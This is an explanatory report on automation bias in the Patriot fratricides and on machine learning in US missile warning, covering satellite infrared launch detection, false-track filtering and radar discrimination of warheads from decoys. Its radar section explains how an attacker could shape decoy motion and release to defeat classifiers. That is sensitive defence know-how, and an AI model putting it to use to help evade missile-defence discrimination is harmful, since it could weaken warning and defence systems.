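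The inquiries also differed over blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight. CENTCOM decided against disciplinary action, according to The Washington Post.

### Did the crews trust the system or misunderstand it?

The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, investigated both shootdowns in 2004. Its team concluded that the crews had relied too heavily on automation, but traced the problem to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for "blind faith in technology".

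In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director either did not know or forgot that readying a launcher would make it fire. This suggests a different kind of error, because a more sceptical officer with the same misunderstanding could have given the same order.

Patriot soldiers later rated misunderstanding as the greater danger. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked each to rank eight problems by their potential harm to a mission, with 8 as the worst. The published scores exclude three of the 29.

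| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Inability to combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one piece of information) | 4.8 |
| Insufficient awareness of the system's current mode | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
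| Having to manage system settings and control firing at once | 2.8 |

These are opinions about risk, and people who trust a machine too much may not notice that they do. Warrant officers who specialise in the system ranked automation bias higher than other soldiers did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that deeper knowledge may make the danger easier to see, but their groups were too small to test this. The two explanations also overlap, because someone who does not understand a system has little basis for deciding when to distrust it.

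### Too little trust

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

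An organisation can also overcorrect. After the F/A-18 incident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles because they often arrive too quickly. The rule caused no known harm because Iraq had no more missiles to fire at the defended areas. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

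Hawley thinks crews should learn from experience which situations the automation handles well and which need closer scrutiny. He does not argue for human control of every shot, because operators who insist on checking each step could be overwhelmed during a large missile attack.

### What the experiments found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) reports a survey experiment on trust in automated advice with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. The experiment also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

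People with the least experience and knowledge of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and people's general trust in AI also affected the results. This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some users worse at judging its advice. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at a single point in time, so they did not show that individuals follow this pattern as they learn. The survey also dates from 2023 or earlier, when far fewer people had used systems such as ChatGPT.

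Horowitz and Kahn defended testing the general public partly by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform the identification task differently. The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely.

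The cadets had taken courses in military decision-making and AI, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the study cannot show that this training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets came from one country while the public sample came from nine. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets also answered about two years or more after the public sample, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

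The size of the groups limits what such a comparison can reveal. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer and about half of them answer yes, the smallest difference that researchers would detect 80 per cent of the time is roughly

2.8 × √[0.25 × (1/236 + 1/702)] ≈ 0.105,

or 10 to 11 percentage points. They would miss a difference of 5 points about three times in four. Several answers per person would improve the precision, but small differences between cadets and civilians could still be hard to find.

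Neither experiment resembles a warning shift, and neither involved a nuclear scenario. The cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. They also lacked years of experience on a particular system.

### Training with planted errors

Trainers can plant errors in exercises so that crews practise catching them. Part of the case for this comes from a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Crews using good warning software could therefore have too few chances to learn when to doubt it. If the software got one report in 1,000 wrong and a crew handled 20 reports a shift, the crew would see an error once in 50 shifts on average.

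The Army tried something similar after 2003. It added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews how to question the software's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes of the same kind still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He blamed short training and a personnel system that reassigned soldiers before they became experts.

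His laboratory also ran a demonstration course, with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, that emphasised deliberate practice over memorised drills. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results but gives no measurements or comparison group, so the evidence is thin. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, crews may start rejecting sound warnings. Trainers can also plant only the errors they think of, which would probably not have included the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm.

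### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An officer's agreement with the software should be more informative if the officer is asked to judge the data before seeing the software's answer. Suppose the software is right 95 per cent of the time, the officer 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In the table, an officer who has seen the software's answer sometimes copies it and otherwise judges independently.

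| How often the officer copies the software | Software errors the officer catches | Chance of error when both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 1.3% |
| Half the time | 40% | 3.4% |
| Always | 0% | 5% |

The officer who never copies the software's answer is less accurate than the software but makes the combined judgement more reliable. When they disagree, the software is right about 83 per cent of the time, so the officer should usually look for more evidence instead of simply overruling it. These invented figures are averages over all events. For a report of an attack, the rarity of real attacks would also matter.

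The calculation explains the idea, but neither it nor the aircraft-identification experiments provide evidence that the idea works with real crews. Participants in the experiments answered before they received advice, so the results show how people revised a first judgement, not whether making one helped them.

The F/A-18 shootdown shows how relying on an independent judgement could fail. A second battery apparently reached its own conclusion, but it used similar equipment that could share the first battery's error. An independent judgement requires a separate person with separate evidence and enough time to use it. A Patriot crew with one minute might not have enough time.

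### Showing the raw sensor data

A crew that can see the measurements behind a classification has a chance to spot a mistake. The false warnings of 1979 and 1980 support this remedy, since direct sensor data helped officers reject them. The Tornado shootdown gives weaker support, because the crew might have recognised an aircraft from its speed, height and changing path, but they had little time and had trained mainly on generic threats.

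Raw data might not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown if interference had created a convincing track, and they can also add to operators' workload. The soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed ranked difficulty in combining critical information as the second most harmful problem, which suggests that more data could hinder an inexperienced crew. The Defense Science Board recommended changing Patriot's software, displays and training together. That is sensible, because operators need to know what an unusual reading means before it can help them.

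### Requiring explicit consent

The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a target. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, except that an order to ready the launchers is not enough to fire one. According to Hawley, it could therefore have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, which followed such an order from the tactical director.

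A consent step would probably not have saved the Tornado, because by the British account the Patriot crew decided to fire. Such a step protects against a machine acting before people intend it to, but not against people agreeing with a wrong classification. Hawley warns that the official requirement for "positive human control" can mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

### From Patriot crews to warning crews

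The Patriot cases are most relevant to the first minutes of a warning, when officers may have little time and data from only one type of sensor. Patriot crews and missile warning officers both work through long routine periods with rare emergencies. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay fully alert in such conditions.

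Warning crews have some advantages. They cannot fire weapons, and officers at other command posts can question their report before a president acts on it. They also regularly see real launches, including tests and, in recent wars, large numbers of regional missiles. That experience should make them better than a newly trained Patriot crew at recognising ordinary launches and common faults.

Patriot crews in 2003 could learn from the nine missiles they engaged correctly. NORAD's crews have often confirmed that a launch was real, but this gives them no practice at recognising a nuclear attack, and every warning of one so far has been false. They might therefore come to trust the software too much when it reports a launch and too little when it reports an attack. An experiment that measured only their average trust in the software could miss both problems.

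## Machine learning in infrared launch detection: the Space Force's FORGE ground system

FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is the ground system that the US Space Force is building to process data from its missile warning satellites. One squadron has used its processing software since September 2025, and the Space Force plans to extend FORGE to strategic warning, the kind that goes to the president, by early 2027. SciTec (2025), which developed the software, says it uses machine learning throughout, but the Space Force's announcements of its delivery do not mention machine learning.

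The algorithms are secret, but open research on the general method gives some idea of where machine learning could help and what new errors it could cause.

### From pixels to a missile track

Software for infrared launch detection typically works in five steps. The table compares conventional methods, in which engineers write the rules by hand, with learned methods. Most learned methods use neural networks, which pass data through many layers of adjustable calculations.

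| Step | Conventional method | Learned method |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Subtract the average of earlier frames or of nearby pixels | A network trained on labelled images estimates the background |
| Threshold the pixels | Keep every pixel that exceeds a fixed multiple of the noise | A network scores each pixel from the pattern around it, and software keeps the high scores |
| Link detections into tracks | Predict the next position and accept a detection close to it | A network examines several frames together, having learned how targets move |
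| Estimate launch point and heading | Fit a model of rocket flight to the track | A network predicts both from earlier or simulated flights |
| Type the missile | Compare its brightness over time with stored signatures | A classifier trained on labelled launches scores each type |

Suppose a pixel has averaged 104 units of brightness over recent frames and now reads 140. Subtracting the average leaves 36 units, which is six standard deviations if the random noise has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 6 units. Noise with the usual bell-shaped distribution exceeds 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million readings. Software with its threshold at that level would keep this pixel.

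Subtraction works less well when the satellite's aim shifts. If a cloud is 200 units brighter than the sea beside it, a shift of a fifth of a pixel can change the pixels along the cloud's edge by 40 units, which exceeds the threshold even though nothing in the scene has changed.

A learned method can use the wider pattern, because a whole edge brightening at once does not look like a rocket. *Decoupled Motion Representation Learning for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes a network that estimates the movement of the whole scene separately from the movement of a small target. In the published examples, the network suppressed false alarms caused by the sensor's motion, while other methods missed real targets or mistook the background for a target. The examples are selected images, so they do not show how often the network fails.

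Errors in heading are largest at the start of a track. If software estimates two positions to within about σ kilometres each, and they are L kilometres apart, the heading is uncertain by roughly √2 × σ/L radians. With σ = 1 and L = 10, that is about 8 degrees, enough to shift an ICBM's predicted path about 900 kilometres sideways over a range of 10,000 kilometres. Once the track is 100 kilometres long, the sideways error falls to about 90 kilometres.

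A learned method could narrow the early estimate using the paths of earlier missiles, but most of those missiles were fired in tests. Russian ICBM tests usually end on the Kamchatka peninsula in Russia's far east. A program trained on them might wrongly predict that a missile heading for North America would land there.

How long a missile's engines burn is a useful clue to its type. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) cites presenters from the consulting firm Booz Allen, who generally allowed about five minutes for boost and the short ascent phase after it, but seven to eight for a North Korean missile. However, software cannot measure the full burn time until burnout. If a missile burns for three minutes and the satellite first detects it after one, a sensor that takes an image every second will record about 120 images of it before burnout. A DSP satellite, which scanned once every 10 seconds,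 would have recorded about 12.

### Why random noise is easy to remove

If a sensor reads a million pixels once a second, and noise exceeds its detection threshold once in a million pixel readings, noise will cause an average of one false detection a second, or 86,400 a day.

Now suppose the software discards a detection unless another appears in the next frame, within the block of nine pixels centred on it, and again in the frame after that. The chance that noise supplies a match in any one frame is about 9 in a million. The expected number of false tracks falls to

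86,400 × (9/1,000,000)² ≈ 0.000007 a day,

or one in about 390 years. The extra frames delay the detection of a real missile by only two seconds.

Near burnout an ICBM covers about 7 kilometres a second, which may be seven pixels, so it could leave the nine-pixel block between frames. A block 15 pixels wide would catch it, but that is too large because it would also let through a false track about every 229 days. Tracking software avoids the need for a larger block by predicting the missile's next position and searching a small block around that point.

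Sensor noise is hardly a problem for a large missile, even before this step. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates that an ICBM's plume would produce a signal 780,000 times the noise of a sensor in geostationary orbit. That margin is very large, though the calculation leaves out the atmosphere and the bright background.

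Engineers could set a much higher detection threshold if ICBMs were the only concern, but the same satellites also have to detect smaller missiles for regional warning. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

### Glint, fires and faulty detectors

The noise calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. Sunlight glinting off a cloud breaks that assumption because it lasts for many frames. Suppose that 100 patches of glint exceed the threshold in a day, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so again a second later in the same or a neighbouring pixel. The matching rule would pass 100 × 0.9², or 81, of them, whereas it passes only one in 12 billion noise detections.

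Fires also last, but they stay in one place, so software can discard most of them by requiring movement. A faulty detector is harder to handle. It gives a high reading at the same place in the image in every frame, so if the satellite's view drifts across the ground, the false signal appears to move with it at a steady speed, much as a missile would.

Each of these sources has its own pattern, and engineers can write a rule for each one they know about. A learned program could weigh speed, brightness, altitude and shape together and find combinations the engineers missed. But it can learn only from the kinds of false signal in its training data. The sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have been a problem for either method if no earlier recording resembled it.

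### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The most specific public claim about machine learning in American missile warning concerns False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. The Space Force article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that the project won an internal competition in 2022 and had a budget of $5.4 million. Northrop Grumman developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS).

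The software takes tracks that the existing algorithms have formed and classifies each as real or false, based on dozens of features such as motion, speed and altitude. According to Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems*, the software draws on archived SBIRS tracks, both real and false.

According to Sodders, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply only about five real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with the six to 20 missiles that Hayes reports in a quiet shift at Buckley. The two counts may come from different stages of processing.

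In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software reportedly removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the same figure for the geostationary satellites, but Northrop claims 70 per cent on its website. Nobody has publicly explained the difference or published an independent test.

Removing 80 per cent would cut the load from about 217 potential events a day to 43, which would help a busy crew. It would do much less to establish that any one track is a missile. If the software passes every real track and 20 per cent of false ones, the odds that a passed track is real increase by a factor of 1/0.2, or five. At Sodders's ratio, crews would still see 240 false tracks for every real one.

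The claim that the software discarded nothing real is hard to assess because the article does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the software missed none of n real tracks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

| Real tracks in the trial | Highest miss rate compatible with no misses |
|---|---|
| 83 (the 1,200-to-1 ratio applied to 100,000 tracks) | About 3.5% |
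| 1,000 | About 0.3% |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% |

A trial with 83 real tracks would be far too small for strategic warning. Developers may well have added real tracks from the archive, but even then the calculation applies only to missiles like those in the archive.

It also matters whether operators still see a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders writes that the software is meant to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that crews would not see them. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a doubtful track and still show it to the operator, who would decide. An operator could then correct a mistake. If the software hid the track instead, the rules that require a person to review each report would offer no protection, because that person would never receive the report.

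The Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025. No public announcement appears to confirm that it did, and Northrop calls the project a "concept" on its page. The Space Force may have put the software into service without saying so, delayed it or dropped it. Its role would be uncertain even if the Space Force had accepted it, because Northrop designed it for the SBIRS ground stations, and the Space Force is replacing the processing there with SciTec's software.

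### What FORGE has delivered

FORGE has four parts: a framework of hardware and basic software, data processing applications, satellite command and control, and relay ground stations. According to DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment*, the Space Force divided the programme this way after its complexity caused development problems.

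The 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley received the framework in April 2024. GPS World reported that in an earlier trial on real events, it had performed "in family with the legacy system", meaning roughly as well. Space Operations Command announced that the squadron had accepted a second delivery on 23 September 2025. That delivery added the processing software, the part most relevant to detection.

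The squadron's operations centre follows regional missile events and collects technical intelligence. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron is responsible for strategic warning, and Sodders wrote in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that it would have FORGE's support by early 2027. DefenseScoop had reported in March 2025 that the framework was already operational there. Both can be right, since the framework is only the platform that runs the processing applications. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that the strategic mission has moved to the new processing software.

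Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, gave SciTec a further $259 million for the framework in April 2025, according to the command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. In October 2026, SciTec's parent company said the command had also used FORGE with data from an experimental wide-view satellite launched in 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*.

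The evidence for machine learning in FORGE is one sentence in SciTec's press release about the September 2025 delivery. Matt McHugh, a SciTec executive and senior technical adviser on FORGE, said the company was delivering "AI/ML throughout the stack", along with better image processing and signal detection. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command each issued a long account of the same delivery. They describe faster processing, greater accuracy and stronger cyber defence, but not machine learning.

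SciTec knows what its software contains, so the claim is probably true in some sense, but "AI/ML" can mean anything from a simple statistical fit to a large neural network. The claim is also advertising, made ten days after the company announced its planned sale to Firefly Aerospace. Firefly Aerospace (2026) later announced an Air Force research contract under which SciTec will use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to detect and track targets. SciTec therefore works on such methods, but the contract is for research on future systems.

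McHugh also said the new processing had "dramatically" increased the system's sensitivity. Neither he nor the Space Force has published how many false tracks accompanied that increase. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the software is better at separating missiles from glint or merely uses a lower detection threshold.

### What open experiments have tested

University researchers work on a similar problem called infrared small target detection. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists 32 datasets for it. Many are small, with a few hundred to a few thousand images of ships, drones or other dim targets. One larger dataset has 200 videos, with 91,021 images in total, showing aircraft and missiles as spots seen from a satellite.

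Even that set is partly artificial. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) describes what is almost certainly the same collection, IRSatVideo-LEO, which combines real satellite images with simulated satellite motion. Another common benchmark, NUDT-MIRSDT, contains 12,000 images made by adding disturbances and synthetic noise to real infrared scenes.

Researchers usually report the share of targets a program detects and the share of pixels it wrongly marks as targets. *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025) uses both measures to test a network on extremely faint targets and on space debris in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At that size, a false-alarm rate of one pixel in a million means about one false pixel per image, which at one image a second would be roughly 90,000 a day before any tracking. A warning crew can therefore learn very little from a rate that looks excellent in a benchmark.

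The tests are also short. At one image a second, the whole missile collection would last about 25 hours, so a program could pass with no false tracks and still produce several a week in service.

Work on civilian satellites gives better evidence about structured false signals. Scientists who look for leaks of methane and other gases from orbit face a similar problem, because the ground can produce patterns that resemble a plume. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) reported that these false signals had so far prevented fully automated detection. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) described an automated system for an instrument on the International Space Station.

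That system uses a neural network to find plume-like shapes, then scores each candidate with a physical model of how the gas absorbs light. The combination far outperformed a network alone and, in two years of data, found 157 methane releases that earlier searches had missed. The researchers attribute this to the two methods' reliance on different evidence, shape for the network and spectrum for the physical model.

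Missile warning could use the same approach, with a network to find candidate tracks and a physical check on their speed, climb and colour. The comparison is limited, because the gas system concentrates on large plumes and is expected to miss some smaller ones, while a warning system has to find every large missile within seconds.

Wildfire detection raises a different problem, the rarity of the target. At Sodders's ratio of 1,200 false tracks to one real one, a program that called every track false would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and would miss every missile. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) avoids this misleading result by measuring average precision, which depends on the share of a program's alerts that are real as its threshold changes. The measurement also uses the full set of test images, without making fires artificially common.

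Few, if any, published experiments appear to identify missile types from their infrared signatures, probably because governments keep the signatures secret. The closest published work uses flight paths. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes a study by Bartusiak and colleagues that used trajectory segments to tell hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre within the atmosphere, from ballistic re-entry vehicles. It also reviews work that predicted glide paths accurately in simulation. Neither result shows that a program could identify a real missile's type from its exhaust during boost.

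### No recordings of a nuclear attack

Satellites have recorded missile tests, training launches, space rockets and large numbers of shorter-range missiles fired in regional wars, but never a nuclear missile attack, because none has occurred. These recordings are good examples of what a burning rocket looks like, and they should be enough to teach a program to tell a plume from glint.

ICBM tests are poor examples of a large attack because they normally involve one missile or a few, often from known test sites. In a mass launch, hundreds of missiles might rise from neighbouring silos within minutes, and their plumes could overlap in the same pixels. Tracking software would then have to decide which detection belonged to which missile, and a mistake could merge two missiles into one track or split one missile into two. Nuclear explosions might blind some sensors, and an enemy might try to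 deceive or damage others.

Labelled data are scarce even for ordinary targets. *Attentional Local Contrast Networks for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2020) states that the difficulty of collecting suitable images had long held back research. However, warning satellites have decades of background recordings that engineers can use without labels. The wildfire researchers taught a network what normal scenes looked like by training it to fill in hidden parts of images, then adjusted it with labelled fires. The same technique could teach a program about clouds and glint, but not about missiles absent from its training data.

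Simulation can supply the missing examples of missiles. An engineer computes a plume's brightness and path, inserts the simulated plume into a real background and repeats the process thousands of times. But the program can learn only the variations the engineer included. It may also learn to recognise marks left by the simulation, such as a slightly too sharp edge, and then do badly on real plumes that lack them.

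Holding back a whole category of data for testing can expose some of these weaknesses. Developers could train a program without any examples of one missile type, or without data from the weeks around an equinox, when unusual sunlight is more likely, and then test it on what they left out. A random split would put near-copies of the same event in both the training and test data, making the program look better than it is.

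### When the satellites change

A new satellite can cause distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, even without a new enemy weapon. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two DSP satellites in September 2026. SBIRS remains, but its replacements will have different sensors, and some will fly in much lower orbits.

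The change in brightness could be large. The infrared light reaching a sensor falls with the square of its distance from the missile, so a satellite 30 times closer receives 900 times as much. *A Computational Framework* gives that ratio for its comparison of low and geostationary orbits. A network that had learned from SBIRS data to recognise missiles partly by their absolute brightness could misclassify one seen from a closer satellite. Engineers can correct for distance, but they also have to allow for different pixels, wavelengths and viewing angles.

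Developers will have little real data from a new satellite until it has been in orbit for some time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of July 2026 says the first of the next geostationary satellites will launch no earlier than October 2026. Anomalies in testing had delayed its flight software. The programme had also dropped plans for a digital twin, a virtual copy of the whole system, because of cost and schedule, though it still uses other simulations. FORGE will later have to handle satellites in medium orbits too. *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Kratos won a $446.8 million agreement for those satellites' ground system, which will connect to FORGE.

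In its 2024 trial of the framework, the Space Force ran the new software alongside the old. This is a sensible precaution that can reveal differences in how the two systems handle ordinary events, but it can't test either one on an event that doesn't happen during the trial.

Stengel told C4ISRNET that when countries modify their weapons, developers must add the new versions to the training scenarios. Developers can do this only for missiles that someone has already observed or modelled, so the training would not cover the first launch of a missile nobody knew about.

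### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A classifier normally has to choose among the categories it was trained on, so it can assign a very high probability to one of them even when the object belongs to none. Suppose it was trained on two missile types. Type A burns for an average of 180 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5, and type B for 300, with a standard deviation of 10. A missile of a third type burns for 130 seconds, which is 10 standard deviations from A's average and 17 from B's. If the missile must be one or the other, A is overwhelmingly more likely, so the classifier will report type A with a probability of nearly 100 per cent.

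A separate check on distance would catch the error. The software could label a launch "unknown" when its measurements are more than four standard deviations from every known type. By chance, this would reject about one in 16,000 real launches of type A. In practice a classifier uses many measurements at once, and they rarely follow neat bell curves, so engineers have to set the limit by testing.

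Engineers can also train a network to reconstruct normal scenes. It will often reconstruct an unfamiliar scene badly, so a large error can serve as a warning. Another method is to train several networks separately and flag inputs for which their outputs differ. If all of them were trained on the same archive, however, they may share the same gap and produce the same wrong answer.

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that could indicate faulty equipment. This might have helped with several past false alarms involving equipment failures. But a program trained on peacetime data would also flag a real mass attack as unusual, because the data contain no such attacks. If crews learned to treat "unusual" as "faulty", they could dismiss a real attack.

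The flag alone should therefore not lower the estimated chance of an attack. It means the classifier's score is unreliable for this event, so the crew has to rely on the measurements, the other satellites and, once the missile has risen high enough, radar.

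## Machine learning in radar: telling warheads from decoys and debris

Once a missile has climbed above the horizon, radar can track each object it has released. A single ICBM may put a warhead, several decoys, a spent rocket stage and loose debris on nearly the same course. Object discrimination means finding the warheads among them. Missile defence operators need it to choose what to hit, and analysts assessing an attack could use it to estimate how many warheads are coming.

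Researchers have tried machine learning on this problem since at least 2010. *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data* (Byl, Demers and Rietman, 2010), funded by the US Army, describes a classifier for synthetic radar data. Most public experiments still use simulated objects, but in a real attack the opponent would decide what the objects looked like.

### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

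Gravity accelerates every object equally, whatever its mass, so a balloon and a warhead released together in a vacuum follow the same path. Air separates them because it slows a light object more. The deceleration is

a = ½ × ρ × v² × C × A/m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the object's speed, A its frontal area, m its mass and C a drag coefficient, about 2 in very thin air.

A decoy balloon one metre across, weighing half a kilogram and travelling at 7 kilometres a second, falls only about 3 metres behind a warhead in a minute at an altitude of 300 kilometres. At 100 kilometres, where the air is about 30,000 times denser, the balloon slows by roughly 40 metres a second every second, while a 500-kilogram warhead of the same size slows a thousandth as much. The difference is then obvious, but the warhead will land in less than a minute.

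The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, puts the midcourse phase at 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. For most of that time, the defence has to rely on each object's appearance and small movements to identify the warhead. A warhead is about a metre long and can resemble a piece of the rocket. According to the panel, aluminium-coated balloons can imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible signatures, and an attacker can hide the warhead inside a balloon.

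### What the echoes reveal

The simplest evidence is the strength of the echo. Engineers express it as radar cross section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. This value rises and falls as an object turns. A spinning cone that keeps pointing the same way may produce small, regular changes, while a tumbling panel returns a strong echo whenever its flat side faces the radar. *Classification of Radar Targets with Micro-Motion Based on RCS Sequences Encoding* (2022) applies a neural network to a sequence of these readings.

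A range profile shows how the echo is spread along the line from the radar to the object. A radar can separate two reflecting points along that line if they are at least c/(2B) apart, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies in the pulse. With a bandwidth of 10 megahertz, that distance is 15 metres, so a warhead appears as a single point. With 1,000 megahertz, it is 15 centimetres, short enough to separate the warhead's nose from its base.

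The profile measures only the length along the radar's line of sight. An object of length L at an angle α to that line appears to be L × cos α long, so a 1.5-metre cone at 48 degrees looks the same length as a one-metre cone seen end-on. A series of profiles taken as the angle changes can resolve the ambiguity.

Movement also changes the echo's frequency by 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. An object approaching at 7 kilometres a second shifts a 10-centimetre wave by 140,000 hertz. Spin and wobble add much smaller shifts, which engineers call micro-Doppler.

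Suppose a warhead's tip is one metre from its centre and its axis wobbles like a spinning top, 5 degrees to each side, once a second. The tip moves at about 0.55 metres a second and shifts the frequency of the radar echo by up to 11 hertz. If the same warhead tumbled end over end once a second, the shift would reach about 126 hertz. Software must remove the shift caused by the warhead's flight before it can measure either pattern.

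The radar's position also matters, because movement across its line of sight produces no Doppler shift. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* (2022) therefore accounts for the viewing angle when generating signatures.

### From an echo to a probability

In *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) divide classification into three steps. Software extracts the changing frequency pattern from the radar echo, reduces it to features such as how quickly it repeats, and assigns the object to a class. A deep neural network can learn the features itself from images of the pattern.

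The network usually ends with a raw score z for each class. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

P(warhead) = e^z(warhead) / [e^z(warhead) + e^z(decoy) + e^z(debris)].

Scores of 2 for warhead, 1 for decoy and −1 for debris give a 71 per cent probability of a warhead and 26 per cent of a decoy, with the rest for debris.

Those percentages reflect the mixture of objects in the training data. Suppose the developers trained the network on equal numbers of each class, but the real group contains 10 warheads, 45 decoys and 45 pieces of debris. Multiplying each probability by the real share of its class, then rescaling so that they total 100 per cent, cuts the chance of a warhead from 71 to 35 per cent. Calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right, therefore depends on a mixture that the opponent controls.

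If several radars observe the same object, software can combine their classifications. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) does this by weighting each sensor's decision. In a simple version, if a radar with a weight of 0.7 reports a 90 per cent chance of a warhead and another with a weight of 0.3 reports 40 per cent, the combined figure is 75 per cent. This helps when one radar has a poor angle or a noisy signal, but much less when a good decoy resembles a warhead on both.

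### What the experiments assumed

The published experiments rest on different assumptions about how decoys move. Wei and colleagues assume that decoys wobble as warheads do, while debris tumbles. Jung and colleagues assume that decoys tumble like debris. Movement alone could pick out the warheads under Jung's assumption, but could only rule out the debris under Wei's. An attacker could make either assumption true by choosing whether to spin the decoys.

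The warhead's own movement is also uncertain. The American Physical Society expects a warhead to tumble unless its designers stabilise it by making it spin. A classifier that has learned to associate tumbling with decoys and debris might then misclassify a real warhead, especially one from a country with less advanced missiles.

*Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates one warhead and six decoys. Track residuals are the differences between an object's measured path and its predicted one. The simulated warhead starts at about 1 kilometre a second, far slower than an ICBM's 7 kilometres a second. The decoys move away from it at roughly 80 to 120 metres a second, so after a minute each would be about 5 kilometres or more away. If an attacker released decoys more gently, the radar would have smaller differences to measure.

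Other work measures an object without classifying it. *L1-Constrained Fractional-Order Gradient Descent for Axial Dimension Estimation of Conical Targets* (Dai, Zhang and Guo, 2025) estimates the length of simulated cones from range profiles. With a measurement error of 0.4 metres, the estimated length stayed within 3.7 per cent of the true value. Such an estimate could help distinguish a warhead from a long rocket stage, but not from a decoy of the same length.

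Noise can sharply reduce accuracy. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network*, tested a network on range profiles of vehicles. Its accuracy was above 93 per cent at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, where the signal is about 32 times as strong as the noise, but fell to 79.96 per cent at 5 decibels, where the signal is about three times as strong.

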